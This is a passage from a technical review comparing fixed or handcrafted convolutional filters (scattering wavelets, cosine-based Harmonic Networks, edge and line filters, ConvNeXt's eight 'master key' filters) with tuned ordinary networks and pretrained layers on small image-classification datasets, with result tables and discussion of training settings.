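| MINC-2500, 0.2% | 11.9% | 9.0% | 15.6% | 15.5% | 15.0% |
| MINC-2500, all | 55.4% | 40.6% | 57.2% | 50.0% | 69.6% |
| SuroTex, 2% | 49.0% | 34.7% | 60.1% | 58.9% | 55.8% |
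| SuroTex, all | 98.8% | 94.6% | 98.9% | 97.6% | 99.5% |

In every comparison, the network did better starting from wavelets than from random weights. On EuroSAT, the advantage shrank from 19 points on the smallest subset to 2.5 on the full training set, and on SuroTex it shrank from 11 to almost nothing. On DTD it stayed at eight or nine points, but even the full DTD training set has only about 3,000 images. The network also always did better when training could adjust the wavelets than when they were fixed, even with one image per class.

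The penalty contributed much less. The strong version lowered accuracy in all eight rows, and a penalty one-tenth as strong usually did about as well as no penalty. Training already used small steps and stopped based on validation accuracy, both of which limit how far the weights move, so an explicit penalty may have had little to add.

As the bound suggests, the gap generally shrank when the filters moved less, but accuracy sometimes fell too. On the full MINC-2500 set, the strong penalty cut the gap from 20 points to 3 but also lowered accuracy from 57.2% to 50.0%. Fixed wavelets had the smallest gap there, 0.4 points, and the lowest accuracy. On EuroSAT, the penalty did not reliably reduce the gap. Its clearer benefit was keeping the trained filters closer to wavelets, which made them easier to interpret.

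Zhang and colleagues also started networks from random weights and penalised their distance from zero, the random start or the scattering weights, to separate the effect of the anchor point from that of the distance moved. Pulling the weights towards the scattering values improved accuracy, whereas pulling them strongly towards zero (the usual "weight decay") reduced accuracy on the full DTD set to 2.5%, about chance level. But they tried only two penalty strengths, and the weaker weight decay sometimes worked well. With 10% of MINC-2500, it raised the random-start network's accuracy from 33.9% to 41.6%, slightly above the 40.7% of the unpenalised wavelet start. Careful tuning of weight decay might therefore remove some of the wavelets' advantage.

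The method lost most clearly to an earlier hybrid design, shown in the last column, which keeps every wavelet fixed but learns how to mix their responses after each round. The hybrid was ahead on MINC-2500 from 1% of the training images upwards and on SuroTex from 5%, although its lead on SuroTex at 5% was within the variation between runs. It led by 12 points on the full MINC-2500 set, but its size may have helped, since it had 9.5 million parameters there and the wavelet start had 2.6 million. On DTD, the hybrid did far worse than the wavelet start. Learning to combine fixed filters can evidently help more than adjusting the filters, as Gavrikov and Keuper's results with random filters also suggested, but not on every dataset.

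### Starting filters taken from the training images

A network's starting filters can come from its training images instead of a designer's formula. Lehmann and Ebner (2021), in *Are Image Patches Beneficial for Initializing Convolutional Neural Network Models?*, copied small image patches into the filters. Accuracy was similar to that of standard random starts, and poorly chosen settings harmed training less.

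In *Pre-Warm*, Martnishn (2026) tested whether summaries of patches work better than raw copies. The method takes 3×3 patches from the first batch of training images and subtracts each patch's average to remove overall brightness. It then summarises the patches using principal components, which are the patterns along which the patches vary most, and k-means, which sorts the patches into 16 groups and averages each group. Whichever summary reconstructs the patches more accurately is written into half of the first layer's 32 filters. The other half start at random, and training can change all 32.

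The table shows the accuracy of a small network with two convolutional layers, and the change in percentage points from each alternative start, averaged over eight runs:

| Dataset | Random start | Raw patches | Principal components | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.28% | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 92.69% | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.44% | +0.21 | +0.98 | +0.34 |
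| CIFAR-100 | 43.08% | +0.08 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88.98% | +0.08 | +0.11 | +0.56 |

Principal components worked best on the photographs in CIFAR, and k-means worked best on the house numbers in SVHN. The changes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST were too small to matter. With 15 comparisons, a few should look significant by chance, but the two gains from principal components on CIFAR and the k-means gain on SVHN remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Raw patches brought no reliable improvement on the colour datasets, so putting image content into the filters was not enough by itself.

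All the gains were below one point, and they came after a short training run of 5,000 steps, so they could reflect faster learning rather than better final accuracy. Martnishn used full datasets and did not test small training sets. The method also failed on ResNet-20, a deeper network, where both summaries and the raw patches did worse than random weights on CIFAR-10. The first layer is a smaller part of that network, and the batch normalisation after it rescales the filters' responses, which may weaken the effect of their starting values.

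## A small fixed set of filters at every layer

Some networks use fixed filters in every layer and learn only how to combine their outputs. On ImageNet, one network with fixed filters in all its main layers lost only about a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Barron's comparison gave a reason to expect a larger loss, because units deep in a network take input from large parts of the image.

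### Separating the filters from the mixing

An ordinary convolutional layer has a separate filter for every pair of input and output maps, so the same weights detect spatial patterns and combine the maps. A layer can split these jobs by applying one filter to each input map and then mixing the results with a 1×1 convolution. Engineers call this a depthwise separable convolution. Here is the count for a layer with 3×3 filters, 64 input maps and 64 output maps:

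| Layer | Weights to train |
|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 9 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 |
| One learned filter per map, then mixing | 9 × 64 + 64 × 64 = 4,672 |
| One fixed filter per map, then mixing | 64 × 64 = 4,096 |
| Nine fixed filters per map, then mixing | 9 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 |

The last row has as many trained weights as the first, so fixing the filters doesn't necessarily make a network smaller. It may not restrict the network either. If the nine filters are linearly independent and the mixing step directly follows them, the layer can form any 3×3 filter, as it can with frozen random filters. Fixing the filters restricts the layer only if there are too few of them to combine into every 3×3 filter, if each map gets just one of them, or if another step comes between the filters and the mixing.

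### Combining smooth filters

Jacobsen, van Gemert and colleagues (2016), in *Structured Receptive Fields in CNNs*, built filters from a bell-shaped blur and its derivatives. The blur's rate of change from left to right is a smooth edge filter, and the rate of change of that is a line filter. Up to the third derivative, there are ten such patterns, φ₁ to φ₁₀. The network learns ten multipliers for each filter it needs:

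Filter = α₁·φ₁ + α₂·φ₂ + … + α₁₀·φ₁₀

For example, 0.87 times the vertical-edge pattern plus 0.5 times the horizontal-edge pattern gives a filter for edges tilted by 30 degrees. Ten multipliers allow a much smaller range of filters than the 121 weights of an ordinary 11×11 filter, and they can only produce smooth ones. Harmonic Networks use the same arrangement with cosine patterns.

Jacobsen and colleagues tested this in an existing design called Network in Network, using 130,000 ImageNet photographs in 100 classes. The blur and first derivatives alone gave 44.8% accuracy. Adding second derivatives raised it to 61.2%, and third derivatives to 63.6%. Fourth derivatives gave no further gain. Adding wider versions of the ten patterns raised accuracy to 69.7%. This network had 94 fixed filters in total, compared with 520,000 learned filters in the ordinary one.

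They then varied the number of classes:

| ImageNet subset | Ordinary network, 7.5 million weights | Fixed patterns, 6.8 million | Fixed patterns, 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, 13,000 images | 77.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| 100 classes, 130,000 images | 67.3% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| 1,000 classes, 1.2 million images | 56.8% | 50.1% | 54.0% |

The larger fixed-pattern network outperformed the ordinary network on the two smaller subsets despite having more weights to train, so its advantage did not come from having fewer trainable weights. The ordinary network overtakes it somewhere between 130,000 and 1.2 million images. But each class kept about 1,300 images, so the smaller subsets also had fewer classes. Training on fewer images of all 1,000 classes would separate the effect of the number of images from that of the number of classes.

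In another test, the network learned the patterns as well as the multipliers. On 100 classes, learning the patterns in the first layer alone lowered accuracy from 68.6% to 64.1%, and learning them in every layer lowered it from 69.7% to 38.0%. The ordinary network also learned all its filters and scored 67.3%, so accuracy probably fell to 38.0% because training failed, not because the network overfit. Jacobsen and colleagues had to lower the learning rate before the ordinary network would train at all, and they don't report a wider search for good settings.

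With 150 training brain scans, the method identified Alzheimer's disease with 97.8% accuracy, compared with 84.2% for an ordinary network of the same depth. The ordinary network was again unstable in training, which may explain some of the difference. Learned combinations also matched scattering on small subsets of handwritten digits. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, they scored 86.3%, compared with 82.3% for an elaborate scattering transform and 91.3% for one of the best learned networks of the time.

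### Sixteen edge filters throughout a network

The network of Linse and colleagues, who work at the University of Lübeck, applies only one of its 16 edge filters to each map after the first layer. It has 1.46 million trained weights, compared with 11.23 million in the ordinary ResNet-18. The seven-point gain on flowers was one of six results:

| Dataset | Training images | Fixed edge filters | ResNet-18 |
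|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 objects | 2,020 | 65.6% | 57.2% |
| Flowers | 2,040 | 80.7% | 73.4% |
| Birds | 5,994 | 53.0% | 58.5% |
| Aircraft | 6,667 | 75.5% | 73.3% |
| Cars | 8,144 | 77.1% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 92.2% | 94.3% |

The two smallest datasets show the largest gains, but size doesn't fully explain the results, since the fixed filters lost on birds and won on the slightly larger aircraft set. Colour may partly explain the loss on birds, because species often differ in plumage colour and filters whose weights sum to zero discard much of that information. It can't be the whole explanation, since flowers differ in colour too.

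The gain on flowers also depended on a change elsewhere in the network. ResNet-18 has connections that carry feature maps past some of its layers, and three of these keep only every second pixel in each direction. Blurring the maps before this step raised the fixed-filter network's accuracy from 72.4% to 80.7%, and the ordinary network's from 73.4% to 74.4%. The fixed filters had a 6.3-point advantage when both networks used the blur, but no advantage when neither did.

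Freezing the edge filters mattered little. When Linse and colleagues let training adjust them, accuracy on flowers was 80.1%, within the variation between runs.

### Edge and line filters at equal size

A second study from Lübeck kept the number of trained weights equal. Linse, Brückner and Martinetz (2024), in *Enhancing Generalization in Convolutional Neural Networks through Regularization*, applied nine edge and line filters to every map, replaced negative responses with zero and then mixed the results. This network has 11.3 million trained weights, the same as ResNet-18. A version with 18 filters has 22.4 million. Each figure is an average over five runs:

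| Filters | Flowers | Birds | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned (ResNet-18) | 73.4% | 58.5% | 73.3% | 77.9% |
| 9 edge and line filters | 84.3% | 61.3% | 79.7% | 82.6% |
| 9 random filters | 78.8% | 60.3% | 74.6% | 79.8% |
| 18 edge and line filters | 85.2% | 63.0% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| 18 random filters | 81.2% | 62.7% | 77.6% | 82.0% |

With the same number of trained weights, the gains were 5 to 11 points on flowers, aircraft and (just about) cars, but only 2.8 points on birds. The gain on birds reached 4.5 points with 18 filters, which doubled the number of trained weights. Linse and colleagues summarise the equal-size gains as 5 to 11 points on all four datasets.

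Nine random filters produced between a fifth and two-thirds of the gain, depending on the dataset. The edge and line filters added another 1.0 to 5.5 points. The random results varied widely from draw to draw, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points on the aircraft dataset.

Linse and colleagues also removed the step that replaces negative responses with zero. With nine edge and line filters, accuracy on birds dropped from 61.3% to 50.0%, well below ResNet-18. On flowers it dropped to 78.3%, still five points above ResNet-18. They report that without this step, the nine filters can be combined to form any 3×3 filter. If so, the network can form the same filters as ResNet-18, and the difference in accuracy must come largely from how training works when filters have to be built from edges and lines. But they also say that every filter sums to zero, and no combination of such filters can respond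 to uniform brightness. In that case the network was still restricted, which could explain part of its deficit on birds.

ResNet-18 may not have been at its best in either Lübeck study. The first used one training recipe for both kinds of network, changed the images only by random cropping and mirroring, and reports no search for better settings. The second used the same recipe on the four small datasets and reused the first study's ResNet-18 results. A better recipe can change such comparisons a great deal, as it did with scattering.

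The gain did not last with more data. On ImageNet, the network with nine filters scored 67.6% and ResNet-18 scored 69.6%. The 18-filter version reached 70.2%, but with twice the trained weights. Linse and colleagues explain that training and test accuracy were already similar, so there was little overfitting to prevent. They left pretraining to future work in both studies, so neither includes the obvious alternative for someone with 2,040 flower photographs, which is to start from a network already trained on ImageNet. The nine-filter network also took about three times as long as ResNet-18 to process each training batch.

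### Eight filters in ConvNeXt

ConvNeXt, a more recent family of networks, already separates filtering from mixing. Each block applies one learned 7×7 filter to each map and then mixes the maps with 1×1 convolutions, so researchers can copy or replace the filters without changing the mixing weights.

In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (2025), Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues proposed that such networks converge on the same general filters whatever the dataset, task or depth. They trained a ConvNeXt on ImageNet's man-made objects, copied its filters into a new network, froze them and trained the rest of the network on natural objects. Accuracy was 86.9%, the same as with filters learned from natural objects. Shuffling the copied filters among the layers lowered it only to 86.2%. Repeating the filters of the first three layers throughout the network left it at 86.9%, so the deeper layers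 did not need filters of their own.

In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) then looked for the smallest set of filters that would suffice. They trained a second network to compress each learned filter to a single number and used it to generate 50 typical filters. They repeatedly removed the filter that mattered least to ConvNeXt's accuracy, and stopped when accuracy began to fall sharply. A second round of the same search left eight filters. Four subtract a pixel from its neighbour, two detect broader edges, one sharpens slightly and one blurs slightly.

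ConvNeXt V2 Tiny has 6,624 learned filters. Without retraining, replacing each one with a scaled and shifted copy of the most similar of the eight filters lowered ImageNet accuracy from 83.0% to 76.7%. When Babaiee and colleagues trained the network with the eight filters frozen, it reached 82.7%. The ordinary version scored 82.5%, or 82.9% with extra pretraining.

In a follow-up, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, replaced the extracted filters with simple formulas for blurs and for differences between blurred pixels. Their results are averages over three runs:

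| Filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| 6,624 learned filters | 82.8% |
| Eight extracted filters, frozen | 82.7% |
| Eight formula-based filters, frozen | 82.5% |
| Eight formulas, with trainable blur widths | 82.6% |

The formula-based network started with a considerable advantage, however. All its other weights came from a network that had already learned, with its own filters, to fill in hidden parts of images. Lindeberg and colleagues also used a fully trained ConvNeXt to choose which of the eight filters each map should get. Their results therefore don't show whether the formulas would work as well with random initial mixing weights, or without a trained network to guide the choice of filters. Someone designing filters for a new kind of image would often have neither advantage. Babaiee and colleagues describe their own 82.7% network as trained from scratch, but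 its filters came from a network trained on ImageNet.

Neither paper makes a fair comparison with random filters. Eight random filters gave 0.1% accuracy, chance level for 1,000 classes, but only in the test without retraining, where the mixing weights still suited the old filters. Gavrikov and Keuper's results suggest that a network trained around frozen random filters would do far better.

### Results on small datasets

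Babaiee and colleagues tested the eight filters on smaller datasets with ConvNeXt Femto, a much smaller network. The second row of results comes from their earlier paper, in which they froze a network's own learned filters and trained everything else again:

| Filters | Flowers | Pets | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 2,040 | 3,680 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Learned in the usual way | 66.0% | 36.3% | 80.4% | 96.9% |
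| The network's own, frozen for a second training run | 69.1% | 52.4% | 82.7% | 97.1% |
| Learned on ImageNet, frozen | 73.2% | 56.0% | 83.2% | 97.1% |
| Eight extracted filters, frozen | 77.7% | 66.4% | 83.1% | 96.3% |

The 30-point gain on pets is less impressive than it looks because the ordinary network was badly trained. Reusing that network's own filters in a second run raised accuracy by 16 points, even though they had been learned from the same 3,680 photographs. One likely reason for the poor training is the recipe, which came from ImageNet and processes 4,096 images before each update, more than the flower or pet training set contains. If the researchers followed it exactly, 300 passes through the data gave only about 300 updates.

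The second training run is a better baseline, although it had twice as much training. Against it, the eight filters gained 8.6 points on flowers, 14.0 on pets and 0.4 on STL-10, and lost 0.8 on CIFAR-10. The gains on the two smallest datasets are still large, and the eight filters beat ordinary training there at all four network sizes tested. But the paper gives no measure of variation between runs, and on flowers one ordinary network scored almost six points lower than the next smaller one.

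Babaiee and colleagues conclude that their filters outperform transfer learning from ImageNet. The comparison doesn't support this, because they copied only the 7×7 filters and trained the mixing weights from scratch. Transfer learning normally keeps the mixing weights too, which make up most of what the ImageNet network has learned.

### Where the learning happens

The 6,624 filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny have 49 weights each, about 325,000 in all. That is around 1% of the network's weights, and almost all the rest are in the mixing steps. Freezing the filters therefore leaves nearly all the weights trainable.

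About three-quarters of the filters also make only minor changes to the maps they receive. When Lindeberg and colleagues matched each learned filter to the most similar of the eight, 63% were closest to the slight blur, 14% to the slight sharpening filter, and 23% to the edge filters. In the extracted blur filter, the centre pixel counts about six times as much as any of its neighbours, so the output stays close to the input.

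The mixing steps can make up for much of what a fixed set lacks. Linse and colleagues point out in their first paper that it doesn't matter which fixed filter is attached to which map, because the previous mixing step can send a feature to a map that has the right filter. Mixing can also produce filters that are missing from the set. For example, two of the neighbour-difference filters have middle rows of 0, −1, 1 and −1, 1, 0. Half their sum is a centred edge filter (−½, 0, ½), and the first minus the second is a line filter (1, −2, 1). In ConvNeXt, the two filters act on different maps, so this works only if both maps carry the same feature. Combining edges and lines over several layers can produce more complex shapes. This is why Barron's lower bound does not apply directly to these networks either.

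Babaiee and colleagues also tried the reverse, freezing the mixing weights and relearning the filters. On 75,000 photographs of food, a network that kept its own filters and relearned the mixing weights scored 87.3%, while one that kept its own mixing weights and relearned the filters scored 63.6%. The second network could have returned to its original accuracy of 87.6% by finding its old filters again, so the drop shows that training failed to find filters that suited the fixed mixing weights. Filters that work with almost any mixing weights are much easier to supply in advance than filters that must suit a particular set.

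Supplying these few, simple filters probably helps on a small dataset because small datasets produce poor ones. The filters make up only 1% of the weights, so freezing them can hardly reduce overfitting by leaving less to learn. On the food photographs, frozen filters learned from the 2,040 flower images gave 79.1% accuracy, eight points less than filters learned from food, while filters from ImageNet gave 87.6%. The flower images contain millions of patches, so in principle they should have been enough to learn general filters. The flower network may not have been trained long enough to do so, in which case longer training would remove part of the advantage of fixed filters.

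## Fixed filters against tuned ordinary networks

Researchers who propose fixed filters usually compare them with an ordinary network trained with settings that suit large datasets. In *Image Classification with Small Datasets*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2022) instead tuned the training settings of an ordinary network and ten methods designed for small datasets, trying the same number of settings for each. Only one of the ten, Harmonic Networks, clearly beat the ordinary network. It uses fixed filters, but so does the scattering hybrid, which performed much worse.

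### The benchmark

The images show everyday objects (from CIFAR-10), birds of 200 species, skin lesions, satellite views of land and medieval handwriting. Most of the datasets have 50 training images per class, but the lesion dataset has 80 and the bird dataset has 30. All methods use WRN-16-8 as the base network for the objects and ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, for the rest. The benchmark allows no outside images or networks trained on them, though one method first trains without labels on the small dataset itself.

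For each method and dataset, an automatic search tried 100 or 250 combinations of learning rate (the size of the training steps), weight decay (how strongly training pulls weights towards zero) and batch size (the number of images per step), along with any settings specific to the method. The search trained on about 60% of the training images and judged the results on the other 40%. Brigato and colleagues ran three searches and then trained ten networks with each set of winning settings, so every figure for a tuned network is an average of 30 runs:

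| Images | Training images | Ordinary, default settings | Ordinary, tuned | Scattering hybrid, tuned | Harmonic Network, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 500 | 46.5% | 55.2% | 53.8% | 58.0% |
| Birds | 5,994 | 53.2% | 70.8% | 55.4% | 73.1% |
| Skin lesions | 560 | 57.3% | 64.5% | 62.1% | 69.7% |
| Satellite views | 500 | 83.5% | 90.6% | 88.8% | 92.0% |
| Handwriting | 600 | 48.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% | 77.3% |
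| Average | | 57.7% | 70.2% | 64.8% | 74.0% |

Tuning alone raised the ordinary network's average by 12.5 points. Harmonic Networks averaged 3.8 points higher than the tuned network and came first on every dataset. The other nine methods averaged less than the tuned network, though four came within a point of it.

The scattering hybrid beat the untuned ordinary network on all five datasets, by an average of seven points, but lost to the tuned one on all five. Tuning the ordinary network also eliminated the hybrid's advantage in the 2018 comparison. With 500 CIFAR-10 training images, the hybrid scored about one point lower than Oyallon and colleagues had reported for it, and the ordinary network scored almost nine points higher than they had reported for it. These new scores came from a slightly harder test set, with near-copies of training images removed.

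Tuning may also explain some of the gains from edge and line filters. Brigato and colleagues tuned a ResNet-18 and got 65.8% after training it on 5,994 bird photographs. In the Lübeck experiments, which used the same number of bird photographs, ResNet-18 scored 58.5% and the best fixed-filter network scored 63.0%. The two groups' procedures may differ in other ways, such as image size, but tuning could account for the fixed filters' whole advantage on birds.

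### How Harmonic Networks work

Ulicny, Krylov and Dahyot (2019), in *Harmonic Networks with Limited Training Samples*, replaced every convolution in a network with a set of fixed filters and a learned mixing step. The filters come from the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG uses to compress photographs. For a grid of K×K pixels, the weight in column x and row y, counting from zero, is:

Weight = cos[π·(x + ½)·u / K] · cos[π·(y + ½)·v / K]

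Each filter has its own pair of whole numbers u and v, from 0 to K − 1, which set how quickly the pattern alternates across and down. With K = 3, the three patterns across a row are:

| u | Weights | What the pattern measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | Average brightness |
| 1 | 0.87, 0, −0.87 | An edge |
| 2 | 0.5, −1, 0.5 | A line |

Combining each pattern across with each pattern down gives nine filters. For example, u = 1 and v = 0 gives a vertical-edge filter in which every row is 0.87, 0, −0.87.

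A Harmonic Network gives up almost no flexibility, because the mixing step directly follows these nine filters and the network can still form any 3×3 filter. When Ulicny, Krylov and Dahyot (2020) rewrote a trained ResNet-50 in this form in *Harmonic Convolutional Networks based on Discrete Cosine Transform*, its accuracy did not change.

The 2019 design builds in a preference for some patterns over others. This preference would vanish if all nine filters were equally strong, because the filters are at right angles to each other. Switching from pixels to cosine patterns would then only rotate the weights, and gradient descent with weight decay works the same way in a rotated space. But the design divides each filter by the sum of its absolute weights, which makes the brightness filter the weakest. For equally strong gradients, one training step then changes the learned filter 1.5 times as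 much along the edge pattern as along the brightness pattern. Weight decay also restrains the brightness pattern the most. In the first layer, the network rescales each filter's responses to the same spread, so that strong brightness responses don't overwhelm weaker ones from fine patterns.

Ulicny and colleagues repeated Oyallon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, taking the hybrid's results from the earlier paper. They also tried keeping only the three smoothest of the nine filters:

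| Training images | Ordinary network | Scattering hybrid | Harmonic, nine filters | Harmonic, three filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.4% | 38.9% | 37.7% | 37.2% |
| 500 | 52.2% | 54.7% | 58.2% | 57.0% |
| 1,000 | 62.8% | 62.0% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| 50,000 | 95.6% | 93.1% | 95.6% | 95.3% |

With all 50,000 images, the Harmonic Network tied with the ordinary network, but the hybrid fell behind. Keeping only three filters removes two-thirds of the weights in the affected layers. This didn't improve accuracy even with 100 images, so the benefit of cosine filters must come from something other than having fewer weights to learn.

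The improvement also seems to come mostly from the later layers. Ulicny and colleagues tested cosine filters in different parts of a 16-layer network on the full CIFAR-100 dataset. Using them in only the first layer reduced the error from 24.1% to 23.7%, while using them in only the later layers reduced it to 23.2%. Using them everywhere gave no further improvement. Results might differ on a small dataset, but this finding makes the benchmark's winner weak evidence for fixing early layers in particular.

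### Why the scattering hybrid did worse

The hybrid may have lost to the tuned ordinary network because scattering averages away detail that the trained layers cannot recover. The results fit this explanation. Its largest losses were 15.4 points on birds and 6.4 on handwriting, where fine details of shape and position often distinguish the classes. It lost by less than two points on the satellite views, where overall texture is probably more useful.

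Another experiment fits it less well. Brigato and colleagues continued training some of the networks on images twice as wide and twice as high. A fixed averaging window then covers a smaller part of each bird or letter, so if blurring were the main problem, the hybrid should have gained the most. It gained the least of the three:

| Network | Birds, standard size | Birds, doubled | Handwriting, standard size | Handwriting, doubled |
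|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4% | 80.6% | 75.3% | 81.5% |
| Scattering hybrid | 52.5% | 58.6% | 65.7% | 68.0% |
| Harmonic Network | 72.3% | 80.5% | 74.6% | 83.4% |

Perhaps the wavelets were the wrong size for the enlarged images. Doubling an image makes its edges and pen strokes twice as wide, and a fixed wavelet can't adjust to this as a learned filter can. The position of the fixed filters may also matter. The hybrid has all of them at the front, while a Harmonic Network has a few in every layer, each set followed directly by learned mixing. Using cosine filters in only the first few layers, and averaging their responses as scattering does, would help separate these explanations, but the benchmark doesn't include this test. It also has no dataset of textures, on which wavelets did best in Gauthier and colleagues' experiments.

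The results on enlarged images also weaken the case for Harmonic Networks, whose lead on birds disappeared. On handwriting, the ordinary network was slightly ahead even at the standard image size in this comparison of ten networks of each kind, although it had been seven points behind over all 30 runs. Much of that seven-point gap may therefore reflect which settings the searches happened to find.

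Harmonic Networks do have a speed advantage over scattering. They processed training images about 10% more slowly than the ordinary network, while the scattering hybrid ran at a third of the ordinary network's speed.

### What the tuned settings do

The default settings were a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001. Brigato and colleagues list examples of tuned settings for the ordinary network, with learning rates from 0.0007 to 0.005, weight decays from 0.002 to 0.06, and batch sizes from 8 to 25. Weight decay in these examples was at least 20 times the default, and about 600 times on satellite images.

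They also trained an ordinary network on 500 CIFAR-10 images with 64 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. At a learning rate of 0.0072, the results included:

| Weight decay | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 46.3% |
| 0.00014 | 45.5% |
| 0.00052 | 46.4% |
| 0.0019 | 51.0% |
| 0.0072 | 58.2% |
| 0.027 | 52.7% |
| 0.1 | Training failed |

Changing this one number raised the score by about 12 points, while cosine filters added 2.8 points on the same kind of images. The best value is easy to miss because it is close to values at which training fails. However, these scores are on the test images, and someone choosing settings without access to those images would usually score below 58.2%.

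Each training step multiplies the weights by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. At each of the five highest learning rates tested, the best weight decay made this product about 0.00005, five times the default.

Brigato and Mougiakakou (2023) explain in *No Data Augmentation?* that weight decay affects how fast the weights change direction when a network with batch normalisation is trained. It doesn't limit the network's capacity, although people often describe it that way. Halving all the weights in a filter doesn't change the output, because batch normalisation rescales the responses. The size of the weights matters only during training, when the same correction changes the direction of small weights more than that of large ones. Gradient steps make the weights grow and weight decay shrinks them, so stronger decay keeps them changing direction faster. Small batches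 make those changes noisier, since each step depends on only a few images.

A network whose weights keep moving like this may have trouble settling on a solution that depends on very exact weights, as memorising individual images often does. Liang and colleagues' theory about where gradient descent can settle is consistent with this. If this is right, the tuned settings do part of what people expect built-in filters to do, steering training away from solutions that fit accidents in the data, but without any built-in information about edges. Similarly, in the least-squares calculations, a fixed layer helped less when the penalty on large weights was well chosen.

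An earlier study, *Further advantages of data augmentation on convolutional neural networks* (2019), found that networks trained on 10% or 50% of the data generally did better without weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units) than with the published settings for both. It suggested that those settings had suited only the full dataset. The benchmark supports this explanation, but its remedy for small datasets is to make weight decay much stronger rather than remove it.

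### Wider networks and better settings

Brigato and Mougiakakou went on to improve the ordinary network, again using 500 CIFAR-10 images. They started with WRN-16-1, which has an eighth of the width of WRN-16-8, and changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Settings chosen on validation images | 53.3% |
| Settings chosen by the size of the weights early in training | 56.9% |
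| No momentum (carrying over part of the previous step) | 58.1% |
| Three times as wide | 62.8% |
| Ten times as wide | 65.2% |
| Three times as many training steps | 65.9% |
| 22 times as wide | 66.5% |

The final network has roughly 80 million weights, nearly 500 times as many as the first, and still learns from only 500 images. It matched the accuracy of the best published methods, which distorted the training images more heavily, whereas it used only mirroring and small shifts. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that built-in filters help by leaving fewer weights to learn. Brigato and Iocchi (2020) had found in *A Close Look at Deep Learning with Small Data* that simple networks could beat the state of the art in some small-data settings, but the later result suggests that large networks can do better with suitable training.

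The first improvement came from not choosing settings by validation accuracy, which was noisy because each of the 200 validation images counted for half a percentage point. The settings with the best validation accuracy, 52.5%, scored 53.3% on the test images, while others with only 45.0% in validation scored 59.8% on the test images. Brigato and Mougiakakou instead took the networks that eventually fitted every training image and picked the one with the smallest weights after the first 50 steps. They developed this rule by comparing it with results on the test images, so those results may somewhat overstate how well it works. *Twin* (2024) presents another method of choosing learning rate and weight decay without validation images, and again uses batches of ten for small datasets.

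Five studies have now trained ordinary networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The fixed filters' advantage shrank as the ordinary networks improved:

| Study | Ordinary network | Fixed filters | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering hybrid, 2018 | 46.5% | 54.7% | +8.2 |
| Harmonic Networks, 2019 | 52.2% | 58.2% | +6.0 |
| Tuned benchmark, 2022 (Harmonic) | 55.2% | 58.0% | +2.8 |
| Scattering with AutoAugment, 2022 | 63.0% | 61.7% | −1.3 |
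| Wider ordinary network, 2023 | 66.5% | not tested | |

The filters, test images and image distortions differ between rows, so the trend is rough. But the benchmark's main finding, that a carefully trained ordinary network is hard to beat, has become stronger since 2022. It is less clear whether Harmonic Networks would keep their lead, because Brigato and Mougiakakou did not try cosine filters in their wider networks or repeat their experiments on the other four datasets.

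The benchmark excludes pretraining on outside images, but Brigato and colleagues separately fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet on three of the datasets. It scored 75.9% on skin lesions, six points higher than the Harmonic Network. On satellite images it scored two points higher, although it could use only three of the images' 13 colour and infrared bands. On medieval handwriting, which looks least like ImageNet's photographs, it scored two points lower.

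## Freezing early layers taken from another trained network

The tuned benchmark did not allow outside images, but most people with a small dataset can download a network already trained on a million photographs. Reusing its early layers clearly helps in many cases. There is much weaker evidence for keeping those layers fixed during further training.

### What to freeze

A pretrained network needs a new last layer because the new dataset has its own classes. Linear probing trains only this layer. Fine-tuning trains every layer, starting from the pretrained weights. The user can also freeze the first n layers and train the rest.

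Yosinski and colleagues give the usual reason for freezing borrowed layers, which is that fine-tuning them may overfit if the new dataset is small and the layers have many weights. If the dataset is large or the layers have few weights, fine-tuning should improve them. By this reasoning, there is the least reason to freeze the earliest layers, since AlexNet's first three hold only about 2% of its weights.

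Freezing early layers also saves computation. Backpropagation computes gradients from the last layer backwards, so it can stop at the lowest layer still being trained.

### Which layers suit a new task

Yosinski and colleagues tested how far up a network the features remain useful. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two groups of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer AlexNet on each group. Then they copied the first n layers of the network trained on A, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from random weights to recognise the classes in B. They did this for every n from 1 to 7.

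A drop in accuracy could mean that the copied features were too specific to A's classes. Splitting the network could also lower accuracy by itself, because neighbouring layers learn together and depend on each other's details. To separate these causes, the researchers also froze the first n layers of network B and retrained the rest on B, so the frozen features were certain to suit the task.

Network B classified 62.5% of new images correctly. Freezing its own first one or two layers and retraining the rest made no difference. Freezing three to six layers lowered accuracy, most at four and five, even though the upper layers could have returned to their old weights. Yosinski and colleagues call this fragile co-adaptation. Training all the layers together had produced a good solution, but retraining only the upper layers did not recover it. With six or seven layers frozen, the drop in accuracy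 almost disappeared, since only one or two layers had to be relearned.

The first two layers of network A worked almost perfectly for B. Freezing the third as well reduced accuracy slightly, and freezing four to seven layers reduced it more. With three to five frozen layers, most of the loss came from breaking the co-adaptation between layers. With six or seven, most of it came from features that were too specific to A.

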